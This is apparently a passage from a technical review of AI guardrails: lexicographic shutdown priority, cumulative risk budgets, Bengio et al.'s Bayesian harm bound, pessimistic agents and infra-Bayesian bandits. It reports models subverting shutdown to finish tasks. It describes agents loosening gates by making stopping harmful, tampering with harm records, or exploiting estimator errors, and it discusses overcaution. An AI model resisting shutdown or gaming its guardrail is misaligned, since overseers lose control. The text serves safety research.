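Stopping can also be unsafe. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot is present. Without a pilot, the system needs some other way to reach a safe state. They argue that a shutdown command should have strict priority over an agent's tasks, and that a large bonus for obeying it cannot provide this. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 10, but not eleven such tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because adding anything to infinity gives infinity, so the agent can no longer tell a good way of complying from a bad one. Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey the command and uses the task only to break ties.

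Benavoli and colleagues are more careful about giving other rules the same priority as the shutdown command. Since driving always carries some risk of killing someone, an absolute rule against killing could forbid driving, which is the problem Harsanyi found in maximin over outcomes. The shutdown command avoids this problem because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. Current models do not always give shutdown this priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A gate should therefore run outside the agent's control, so that it can block an action without the agent's cooperation.

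A default that is harmless at the start of a task can become harmful halfway through. Suppose the database change has two steps, and stopping after the first leaves the data in a state worth −40. If the second step gains 10 or loses 100 as before, its threshold rises from 10/110 to (10 + 40)/110, or about 0.45. With an upper probability of harm of 0.15, Γ-maximin now allows a step that it would have blocked at the start. This is reasonable after an honest mistake, but it also lets an agent loosen the gate by first creating a situation in which stopping does harm. Before the first step, the gate should check that the agent can either finish the whole task or undo it.

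### Risk that accumulates over a task

A limit on each action can permit high risk over a long task. If an agent takes 25 independent actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. If the actions are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, with the minimum reached if the same hidden fault causes every harm.

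If the losses from separate harms simply add up, the earlier result about sums applies, and the 1/11 threshold for each action is enough. That threshold is not enough when one harm would ruin the whole task, or is so serious that it should not happen even once.

In that case, the designer can apply the threshold formula to the task as a whole:

1. Estimate the gain G from completing the task without harm and the loss L if any harm occurs.
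2. Set the task's limit at G/(G + L). If G is 250 and L is 2,250, the limit is 0.1.
3. Divide the limit among the steps. For 25 steps, each may have an upper probability of harm of 0.1/25 = 0.004.

The division works whether or not the steps are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Assuming independence would raise the per-step limit only to about 0.0042, so there is little reason to risk the assumption.

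If most steps are routine, equal shares give them more of the limit than they need. It is better to keep a running budget and subtract from it each step's upper probability of harm, given everything that has happened so far. If 20 routine steps use 0.0005 each, the other five can use 0.018 each. As long as the upper probabilities are correct, the total probability of harm stays within the limit, even if the agent chooses later steps in light of earlier results.

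Two systems track risk across steps, but both use estimates instead of bounds over a credal set. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a gate that can pass, hold or block each proposed action. A learned model predicts the action's effect and scores both its immediate hazard and the risk built up so far. If the evidence is weak or the accumulated risk is high, the gate holds the action, which triggers a cautious intervention. This can catch an action that looks harmless alone but completes a harmful sequence. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a risk budget for the whole workflow. Before each step, the system compares the estimated tail risk, a measure of how bad the worst cases could be, with the remaining budget. If a step would use exactly the remaining budget, it goes ahead and the workflow then stops. If a step would exceed the budget, the system rejects it, restores the previous state,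 rules that action out and has the agent try another.

Repeated attempts add risk that the budget may not include. Suppose the gate underestimates the risk of 1% of harmful actions and lets them through. If its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 50 different harmful actions has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through. The designer can limit attempts, or send the task to a person after a few rejections.

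The budget must also cover the right period. An agent that gets a new allowance of 0.1 for every task can do as much harm over 25 short tasks as over one long task with a limit of 0.1 per step. If many agents change the same database, giving the database its own monthly budget and counting every agent's actions against it makes more sense.

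## A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

A risk budget limits the total harm only if the gate's upper probabilities of harm are correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2025) shows how a guardrail could calculate such probabilities from data and proves that they are probably high enough.

They start with a committee in which each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate cannot be lower than the true probability. But theories are rarely equally plausible, and a large enough committee will include someone who expects disaster from every action, so the difficulty is deciding whom to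 leave out.

### Theories, posteriors and harm

A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. The theories must be countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. Theory i starts with a prior weight P(i). After some data arrive, Bayes' rule gives its posterior weight:

P(i | data) = P(i) × P_i(data) / [sum over all theories j of P(j) × P_j(data)],

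where P_i(data) is the probability that theory i gave to those data. Harm is a variable H that equals 1 if the action does harm and 0 otherwise. For each proposed action, every theory gives a probability that H = 1. The guardrail needs a number at least as high as the probability from the true theory, without knowing which theory is true.

Suppose four theories about a database change remain after some testing.

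| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The products add up to about 0.038, the ordinary Bayesian estimate of the probability of harm. If theory 3 is true, this estimate is too low by a factor of five.

### Independent observations

The easier result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the theories are all distinct and the true one has a prior above zero, its posterior almost surely tends to 1. The true theory therefore has the highest posterior from some point on.

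The guardrail then uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. This theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's, and its posterior is no higher, so its harm probability must be at least as high. In the table, this is theory 4, so the guardrail reports a harm probability of 0.9. With more data, the posteriors might become 0.98, 0.019, 0.0009 and 0.0001. Theory 1 would then have the highest product, so the reported probability would fall to 0.001.

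The proof doesn't establish when the true theory will have the highest posterior, and until then the reported figure can be too low. If theory 4 were true but had a posterior of only 0.01, theory 3 would have the highest product and the guardrail would report 0.2 instead of 0.9. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, which chooses each action based on earlier results.

### Dependent observations

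Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1. For example, two theories might make the same predictions about everything the agent tries, and then no amount of data will distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues instead prove that the true theory's posterior is unlikely to ever fall very far.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Suppose there are two theories, each with a posterior of 0.5, so W = 2. The true theory gives an alarm a probability of 0.5, and its rival gives it 0.9. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. If the alarm stays silent, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average of W is still 2.

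This is no accident. After an outcome z, the new value of W is

[sum over j of P(j) × P_j(z)] / [P(true) × P_true(z)],

where the P(j) are the current posteriors. To average over outcomes, multiply each value by its true probability, P_true(z), which cancels the same factor below the line. What remains adds up to 1/P(true), the old value of W. If a rival theory allows an outcome that the true theory rules out, part of the sum is missing and the average falls. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale.

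A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, because a higher chance would make playing until then profitable on average. Ville's inequality extends this to any non-negative supermartingale, so the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

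In general, this bound cannot be improved much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while its rival gives that observation a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. Then 5% of the time, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0005 and stays there.

### The theories kept at level α

The guardrail can now decide which theories to keep:

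1. Rank the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest.
2. Divide each theory's posterior by the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Keep the theory if the result is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
4. Report the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

For the four theories, step 2 gives 0.6/0.6 = 1, 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33, 0.08/0.98 ≈ 0.082 and 0.02/1 = 0.02.

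| α | Theories kept | Reported probability of harm | Guarantee if all priors are 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | none |
| 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.01 | all four | 0.9 | 96% |

The Bayesian average was 0.038, so the "worst case" at α = 0.1 is about a quarter of the average. A guardrail with a limit of 0.03 would allow the action at α = 0.1 but block it if it used the average. Taking the maximum over a set of theories is more cautious than averaging only if the set includes the theories that make the average high.

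The last column comes from the condition that α must be less than δ times the true theory's prior. The totals in step 2 never exceed 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays at or above δ times its prior. If α is below that level, the true theory stays in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. With a prior of 1/4 and α = 0.05, the condition holds for any δ above 0.2, which gives the 80%.

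The guarantee covers every time step and every possible action at once, because the set of theories does not depend on which action the agent proposes. The agent therefore cannot defeat it by searching for an action on which the bound fails. But the designer has to assume a minimum prior for the true theory, and with many theories that minimum is small. For a thousand equally likely theories and a guarantee of 95%, α must be below 0.00005.

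Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that avoids building the set. The bound is the highest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 0.2, the example gives 0.018/0.05 = 0.36, compared with 0.2 from the set. With δ = 0.04, it gives 1.8, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

### The link to Γ-maximin

This method can be expressed as Γ-maximin, though the paper's main text doesn't present it that way. Each theory that the guardrail keeps gives one distribution over two states, harm and no harm. We can define the credal set as these distributions and all their mixtures. Adding the mixtures doesn't raise the highest probability of harm, so the reported figure is the upper probability of harm over the credal set.

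The guardrail rejects an action if this figure exceeds a limit C. Like any cap on the upper probability of harm, it makes the same decision as Γ-maximin if C equals the action's own threshold, which is 1/11 for the database change. With that limit, the guardrail allows the change at α = 0.1 and blocks it at α = 0.05, where the lowest expected utility is 10 − 110 × 0.2 = −12.

The theorem gives a probability that the credal set contains the true distribution, which Γ-maximin doesn't supply. The construction also resembles Gärdenfors and Sahlin's, since the posteriors determine which theories are in the set and then have no further influence. A theory just above the cut-off can therefore determine on its own whether an action is blocked, even though it would have no effect if its posterior were slightly lower.

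### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. In each round, an agent pulls one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around this average with a variance of 1.

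If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between safety and something the user wants, such as profit. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each corresponds to a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of the limit C:

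- The cheating guardrail uses the true probability of harm.
- The averaging guardrail uses the Bayesian average.
- The independent-data guardrail uses the theory with the highest product, although the observations here are not independent.
- The level-α guardrail uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps.

With a low enough limit, the cheating guardrail led to almost no deaths. At a limit of C = 0.1 it led to many, because risk accumulates over 25 steps. The averaging guardrail also avoided deaths at low limits, but at higher limits it led to frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

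The results for the level-α guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce the reward. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the higher limits. The independent-data guardrail was about as restrictive as the level-α guardrail with α near 0. With α in the middle of its range, the level-α guardrail did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than plain averaging.

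So the experiment gives no practical reason to prefer the level-α guardrail to averaging. However, the setup favoured averaging, because the simulation drew each hidden list from the same prior that the agent used. This makes the Bayesian average correct on average over many episodes. A designer would want the extra caution mainly in case the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for most of these settings. With a prior of 1/1,024, it gives none for any α above about 0.001. In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random. At larger values of α, the reported figure was above the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem requires, but it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall rate came from safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

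### Overcaution and the pessimistic agent

The restrictive results at small α reflect a general problem, which is that a theory can fit any amount of data and still predict disaster for an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

The suggestion comes from earlier work by one of them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that selects models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This is Γ-maximin applied to whole policies. For the four theories in the example, β = 0.8 would keep two and β = 0.95 would keep three.

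The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose an action. It does so if its own worst-case value is zero, or if it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better, using a model of the mentor and a model of the world drawn at random from its posteriors. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

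The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Any such event E has a "doomed copy" of the true world, which is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. By the same supermartingale argument as before, the true model's posterior probably never falls far. The copy's posterior doesn't either, because no observation before E can distinguish the two. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the copy in its set of models. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

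The probability that the agent never causes E first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the doomed copy. If w is one in 100,000, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Nobody has to define which events are bad, which is a great advantage. But the agent avoids useful novelties for the same reason it avoids catastrophes.

If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, this refutes the doomed copy, and the agent can cause E itself from then on. A guardrail could learn in the same way from people's harmless actions, but only as fast as people are willing to try those actions first. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models.

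In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtained similar caution without a worst case over models. Their agent averages over models using a single prior. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a very bad reward of −L possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. In one variant, the bad reward lasts forever once it arrives. If L is 100, an immediate 3.8% chance of that outcome gives an expected value of at most 0.962 − 3.8, or about −2.8. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best expected value falls to −1 or below.

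Ebtekar and Cohen prove a tighter safety bound and a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, which was missing from the 2020 paper. This weakens the case for using Γ-maximin to make an agent cautious about novelty, because an agent that uses ordinary expected value can be similarly cautious if the possible loss is severe enough.

### Computing the bound and defining harm

A computer can list 1,024 theories but not every plausible theory of how an AI agent's actions affect the world. The level-α guardrail needs the posteriors and, for every proposed action, a search for the most alarming theory in the set. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posteriors alone. They propose training a neural network in advance to estimate the posteriors quickly at run time, and using related sampling methods for the search.

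In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio adds that more computing power brings such estimates closer to the exact posterior, even without more data. Safety might then improve as AI systems grow. But more computation cannot correct a bad prior or make up for missing data.

The theorem also needs a harm variable, and nobody can list every harmful result in advance. The proposal is to state the rule in ordinary language and let different theories contain different interpretations of it. The guardrail would use the strictest plausible interpretation. This protects against a convenient misreading, but it could block many actions if, for example, one plausible interpretation counted every slow query as harm.

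The system may also observe only a record of harm. While the record is accurate, a theory in which H means "harm occurred" and a theory in which H means "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the record. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, which is the correct one, the guardrail can block the initial attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the correct theory.

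Errors in a learned estimator can also undermine the guarantee. The theorem covers every action at once only if the posteriors are exact. A neural network will underestimate the risk of some actions, and an agent under pressure to get its proposals approved may learn to find those actions. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility but leave open how to correct for it.

Testing whether the estimates are consistent with one another is a partial check on their accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer a hidden fact from evidence. In the four-theory example, this law requires a direct estimate of 0.038. If the model directly estimated 0.005, a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would allow or block the action depending on how someone asked the question. A model could pass such a test and still give inaccurate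 estimates.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates how likely events are and has no stake in what happens. It would assess other systems' actions and block those that might do harm.

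The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out a different rule from the level-α guardrail. Its guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold. The paper also calls this threshold α, but it is unrelated to the level α that selects theories.

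If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.038, the log-odds rise by about 3.7. A rise from one in a million to 39 in a million raises the log-odds by almost the same amount, although the added risk is about a thousand times smaller. The rule therefore responds to relative increases in risk, whereas Γ-maximin with a fixed gain and loss responds to the absolute probability.

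Both probabilities come from a single approximate posterior, so the rule averages over theories instead of taking a maximum over a set. If a theory with a posterior of 0.02 predicts a high probability of harm, only 2% of that probability enters the estimate. The designer can lower the threshold to allow for errors, but that margin isn't tied to any particular theory. The paper also assumes that withholding is the safe option and says that an agent's actions would need a separately chosen conservative default.

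Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would cause too much harm despite the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in training rewards this. They also concede that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

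This addresses the worry that the estimator has goals of its own. It doesn't cover unintended errors from limited data or computation, and it treats separately whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. A maximum over plausible theories might help in those two cases. The paper proposes experiments but doesn't test a working guardrail, so it provides no evidence yet that averaging is cautious enough.

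Publishing a risk estimate can also change the risk. Operators who read that an action is safe may stop watching it. The 2026 predictor paper requires an estimate that remains correct after its release, but there may be several such estimates or none. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a credal set instead and gives a way to select one self-consistent set. A gate could then use the set's upper probability of harm.

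### If the true theory is missing

Both harm bounds assume realisability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show how learning can fail otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories on the list give heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The gap between the number of heads and tails swings without limit in both directions, so the probability of each theory keeps moving between nearly one and nearly zero.

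At α = 0.01, the guardrail drops the second theory whenever heads lead by three or more, and drops the first whenever tails lead by three or more. If the first theory gives an action a harm probability of 0.001 and the second gives it 0.5, the reported figure keeps switching between 0.5 and 0.001. The true probability of harm could be above 0.5.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an internet forum, argues that assuming the list contains the truth moves the safety problem instead of solving it. To know that the assumption holds, we would have to know that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could arise, and a working guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary. The note still calls the paper a precise and honest first step that others can continue.

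The objection is strong for an agent that can act almost anywhere, but weaker for a narrow task, where engineers may be able to list the ways a system can fail. Realisability is also sufficient but not necessary for the bound. Even if every theory on the list is wrong, the reported figure will still be above the true one if the guardrail keeps a theory that is pessimistic enough. Nobody has proved that it will keep such a theory, though.

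One reply is to use a very broad prior, but every added theory leaves less weight for the true one. A lower α is then needed, and the guardrail becomes overcautious again, as it was in the bandit experiment. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could give the true model much more weight, but only if the original prior included it.

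Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories that describe only what could go wrong with a particular action, which might avoid the need for a single correct model of everything. They also note that, for independent data, the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is not among those considered. But closeness here is measured by how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory that predicts ordinary log entries almost perfectly can still be badly wrong about a kind of harm that has never occurred.

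## Learning when no hypothesis describes the world exactly

Both harm bounds in the previous section require the true theory to be on the list, but there are general reasons to expect it won't be. An AI system is a small part of the world it has to describe. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any family of distributions containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

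The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes the other's strategy is on some list. Suppose the list contains only simple patterns, such as "always play heads" and "copy the opponent's last move". To do well against all of them, Alice needs a strategy that watches Bob and adapts, and no such strategy is on the list. If Bob reasons the same way, both face an opponent they have ruled out. Adding the adaptive strategies to the list doesn't obviously help, because the players then need a strategy that does well against those too. The grain of truth problem, which is still open, is to find a general and natural list that contains its own best learner.

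One response is to assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this guarantee is hard to achieve. In simple repeated choices, the possible shortfall grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class. In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, the agent usually needs a prohibitive amount of data.

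### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism lets each hypothesis be a credal set. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces it for cases where an agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible when it starts learning.

In the previous section's example of a fair coin, both theories on the list were false, but the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 is true. It remains true even if the probability changes with every toss, for any reason, as long as it stays in that range.

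*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a more practical example, a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. People in one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed, and the system can learn it. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The system never has to predict the split, because it only looks for the light timings that minimise the total wait under the worst possible split.

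Alice can describe Bob in the same way. Say they each show a coin, and Alice wins 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. "Bob may do anything" is true whatever algorithm Bob runs, and Alice can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing her coin. "Bob shows heads with probability at least 0.6 every time" may also be true. If it is, Alice can guarantee an average of 0.6 by always showing heads. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once. A learner that does well on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones.

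This weakens the realisability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one hypothesis on the list must still be true. A designer can always meet that requirement by adding the hypothesis "anything may happen", but the guaranteed value is then only that of the worst possible outcome, and a gate that relied on it would block every risky action. A useful hypothesis has to rule something out, which means it could be false. As with exact theories, finding a hypothesis that is both true and informative is easier for a narrow task such as traffic control than for an agent that can act almost anywhere.

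### Robust bandits

The simplest setting for learning with such hypotheses is the robust bandit, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit. It has a set of arms (the available actions), a set of outcomes, and a known reward r(x, y) for choosing arm x and getting outcome y. A hypothesis h assigns each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. An adversary starts by choosing the true hypothesis, h\*, from a known list and keeps it secret. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

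1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x).
3. An outcome y is drawn from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives r(x, y).

The adversary sees the chosen arm before acting and can use the whole history. Like the opponent in the earlier game against nature, it represents everything the hypothesis leaves open, such as the choice between beach and cinema.

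The value of an arm under h is its lowest expected reward over h(x). The maximin value V is the highest of these, so it is what someone who knew h could guarantee by following Γ-maximin. If V\* is the maximin value of the true hypothesis, the learner's regret is

R_T = T × V\* − (expected total reward over the T rounds).

A good learner keeps the total shortfall R_T small for every hypothesis on the list, whatever the adversary does. If R_T grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

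Suppose an AI agent moves files every night using method A or method B, and receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Other programs on the server affect method A unpredictably, so each hypothesis gives only a range for method A's chance of success.

| | Method A | Method B | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7, from A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5, from B |

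The agent tries A for 50 nights, keeps it if it succeeds on at least half of them, and otherwise switches to B. This test gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time under either hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true and the adversary always sets A's chance of success to 0.1. Over 1,000 nights, the agent can expect 50 × 0.1 + 950 × 0.5 = 480 successes. Someone who knew that hypothesis 2 was true would have used B throughout and expected 500, so the regret is 20.

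If hypothesis 1 is true and A succeeds with probability 0.7, the regret is close to zero. If A succeeds with probability 0.9, the regret is about −200, because the agent does better than the hypothesis guarantees.

Regret is often defined more strictly, by comparing the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use the maximin value instead, partly because in some problems with several steps per round, the stricter form of regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

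Older methods are enough when there are only a few arms. The Exp3 algorithm collects nearly as much reward as the best fixed arm in hindsight, even against an adversary. The Γ-maximin arm for the true hypothesis has an expected reward of at least V\* in every round, so the best fixed arm does at least that well. Exp3 therefore has low regret in a robust bandit too. The new theory is for problems like the traffic lights, where there are infinitely many arms and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

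### How quickly the shortfall shrinks

Kosoy's algorithm for these larger problems works in cycles:

1. Keep the set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far.
2. Pick the one with the highest maximin value.
3. Play its Γ-maximin arm until the average outcome can shrink the set substantially.
4. Drop the hypotheses that conflict with that average, and start again.

Kosoy proves that the regret over T rounds is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the total regret by about ten but divides the regret per round by about ten. No learner can improve on √T in general, because robust bandits include an older class of problems for which researchers had already proved that limit. If there is a "gap", as in the file example, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T. A gap means roughly that whenever a wrong hypothesis recommends a bad arm,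 the outcomes visibly contradict that hypothesis.

The theorem requires each hypothesis to fix some averages exactly, as the traffic hypothesis fixes the total number of trips. Hypotheses that only set limits can be much harder to learn. For one such family in D dimensions, Kosoy finds that regret must grow at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), which is T^0.9 when D is 21. This matters for a gate because "the probability of harm is at most 0.15" is a limit. But the difficulty comes from having a large family of arms and hypotheses. The file example is easy to learn even though its hypotheses are ranges.

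Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which lists of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to some power below 1. Their answer depends on how much reward a learner may have to give up while learning almost nothing. They consider hypotheses whose predictions are within a distance ε of the learner's own, and measure the loss that remains under the best choice of actions. The list is learnable in this sense if the learner can predict well enough and this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. It is not learnable if the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

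When hypotheses are credal sets, a learner's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, a true hypothesis might give an arm an expected reward of at least 0.7, while the arm yields 0.8 and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. Appel and Kosoy solve this by generating predictions from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so nobody can keep winning and both kinds of error must stay small.

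For Kosoy's linear problems, this approach improves the regret bound from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, where each round is an episode of H steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so for a million episodes the factor that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

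### Which problems a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak give the first learner of this kind whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Its regret is again of order √T. The set of arms and the set of possible outcomes must each be a ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must link the arm to the expected outcome by linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak first reached a bound of order T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved to √T.

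Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.
- The coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

The first change matters most here, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as "no harm", "outage" and "data loss", form a simplex. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak show that, for the simplex, a fast way to find the best arm would also solve the well-known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

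Learning with low regret can be computationally hard even when the best arm for each hypothesis is quick to find. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k nodes, and the best arm is to name that group. The adversary can keep showing the learner a network in which some group of k nodes is fully linked. Every such group fits the evidence, so a learner with low regret would have to find one, which is another NP-hard problem.

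These results concern problems whose size grows without limit. A gate that chooses between allowing an action, blocking it and asking a person has only three arms, so Exp3 would be fast enough. The hardness results matter for an agent that must choose among a huge number of plans.

### The first infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues, whose finite version of the infra-Bayesian update appeared earlier, built the first working reinforcement-learning agent based on this theory. They tested it on three small problems and measured its regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true environment.

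In the first problem, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm would pay, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can fall short by 0.5. The comparison favors the new agent because the Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on a single corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

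The second problem is Newcomb's problem, where the environment responds to the agent's policy. One box holds $1. Another holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent correctly switches from two boxes to one at that point. But it knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tests whether it can evaluate whole policies, not how it handles ambiguity.

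The third problem is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The published figures imply a 1% chance of this penalty per pull and 100 rounds per run. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

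| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
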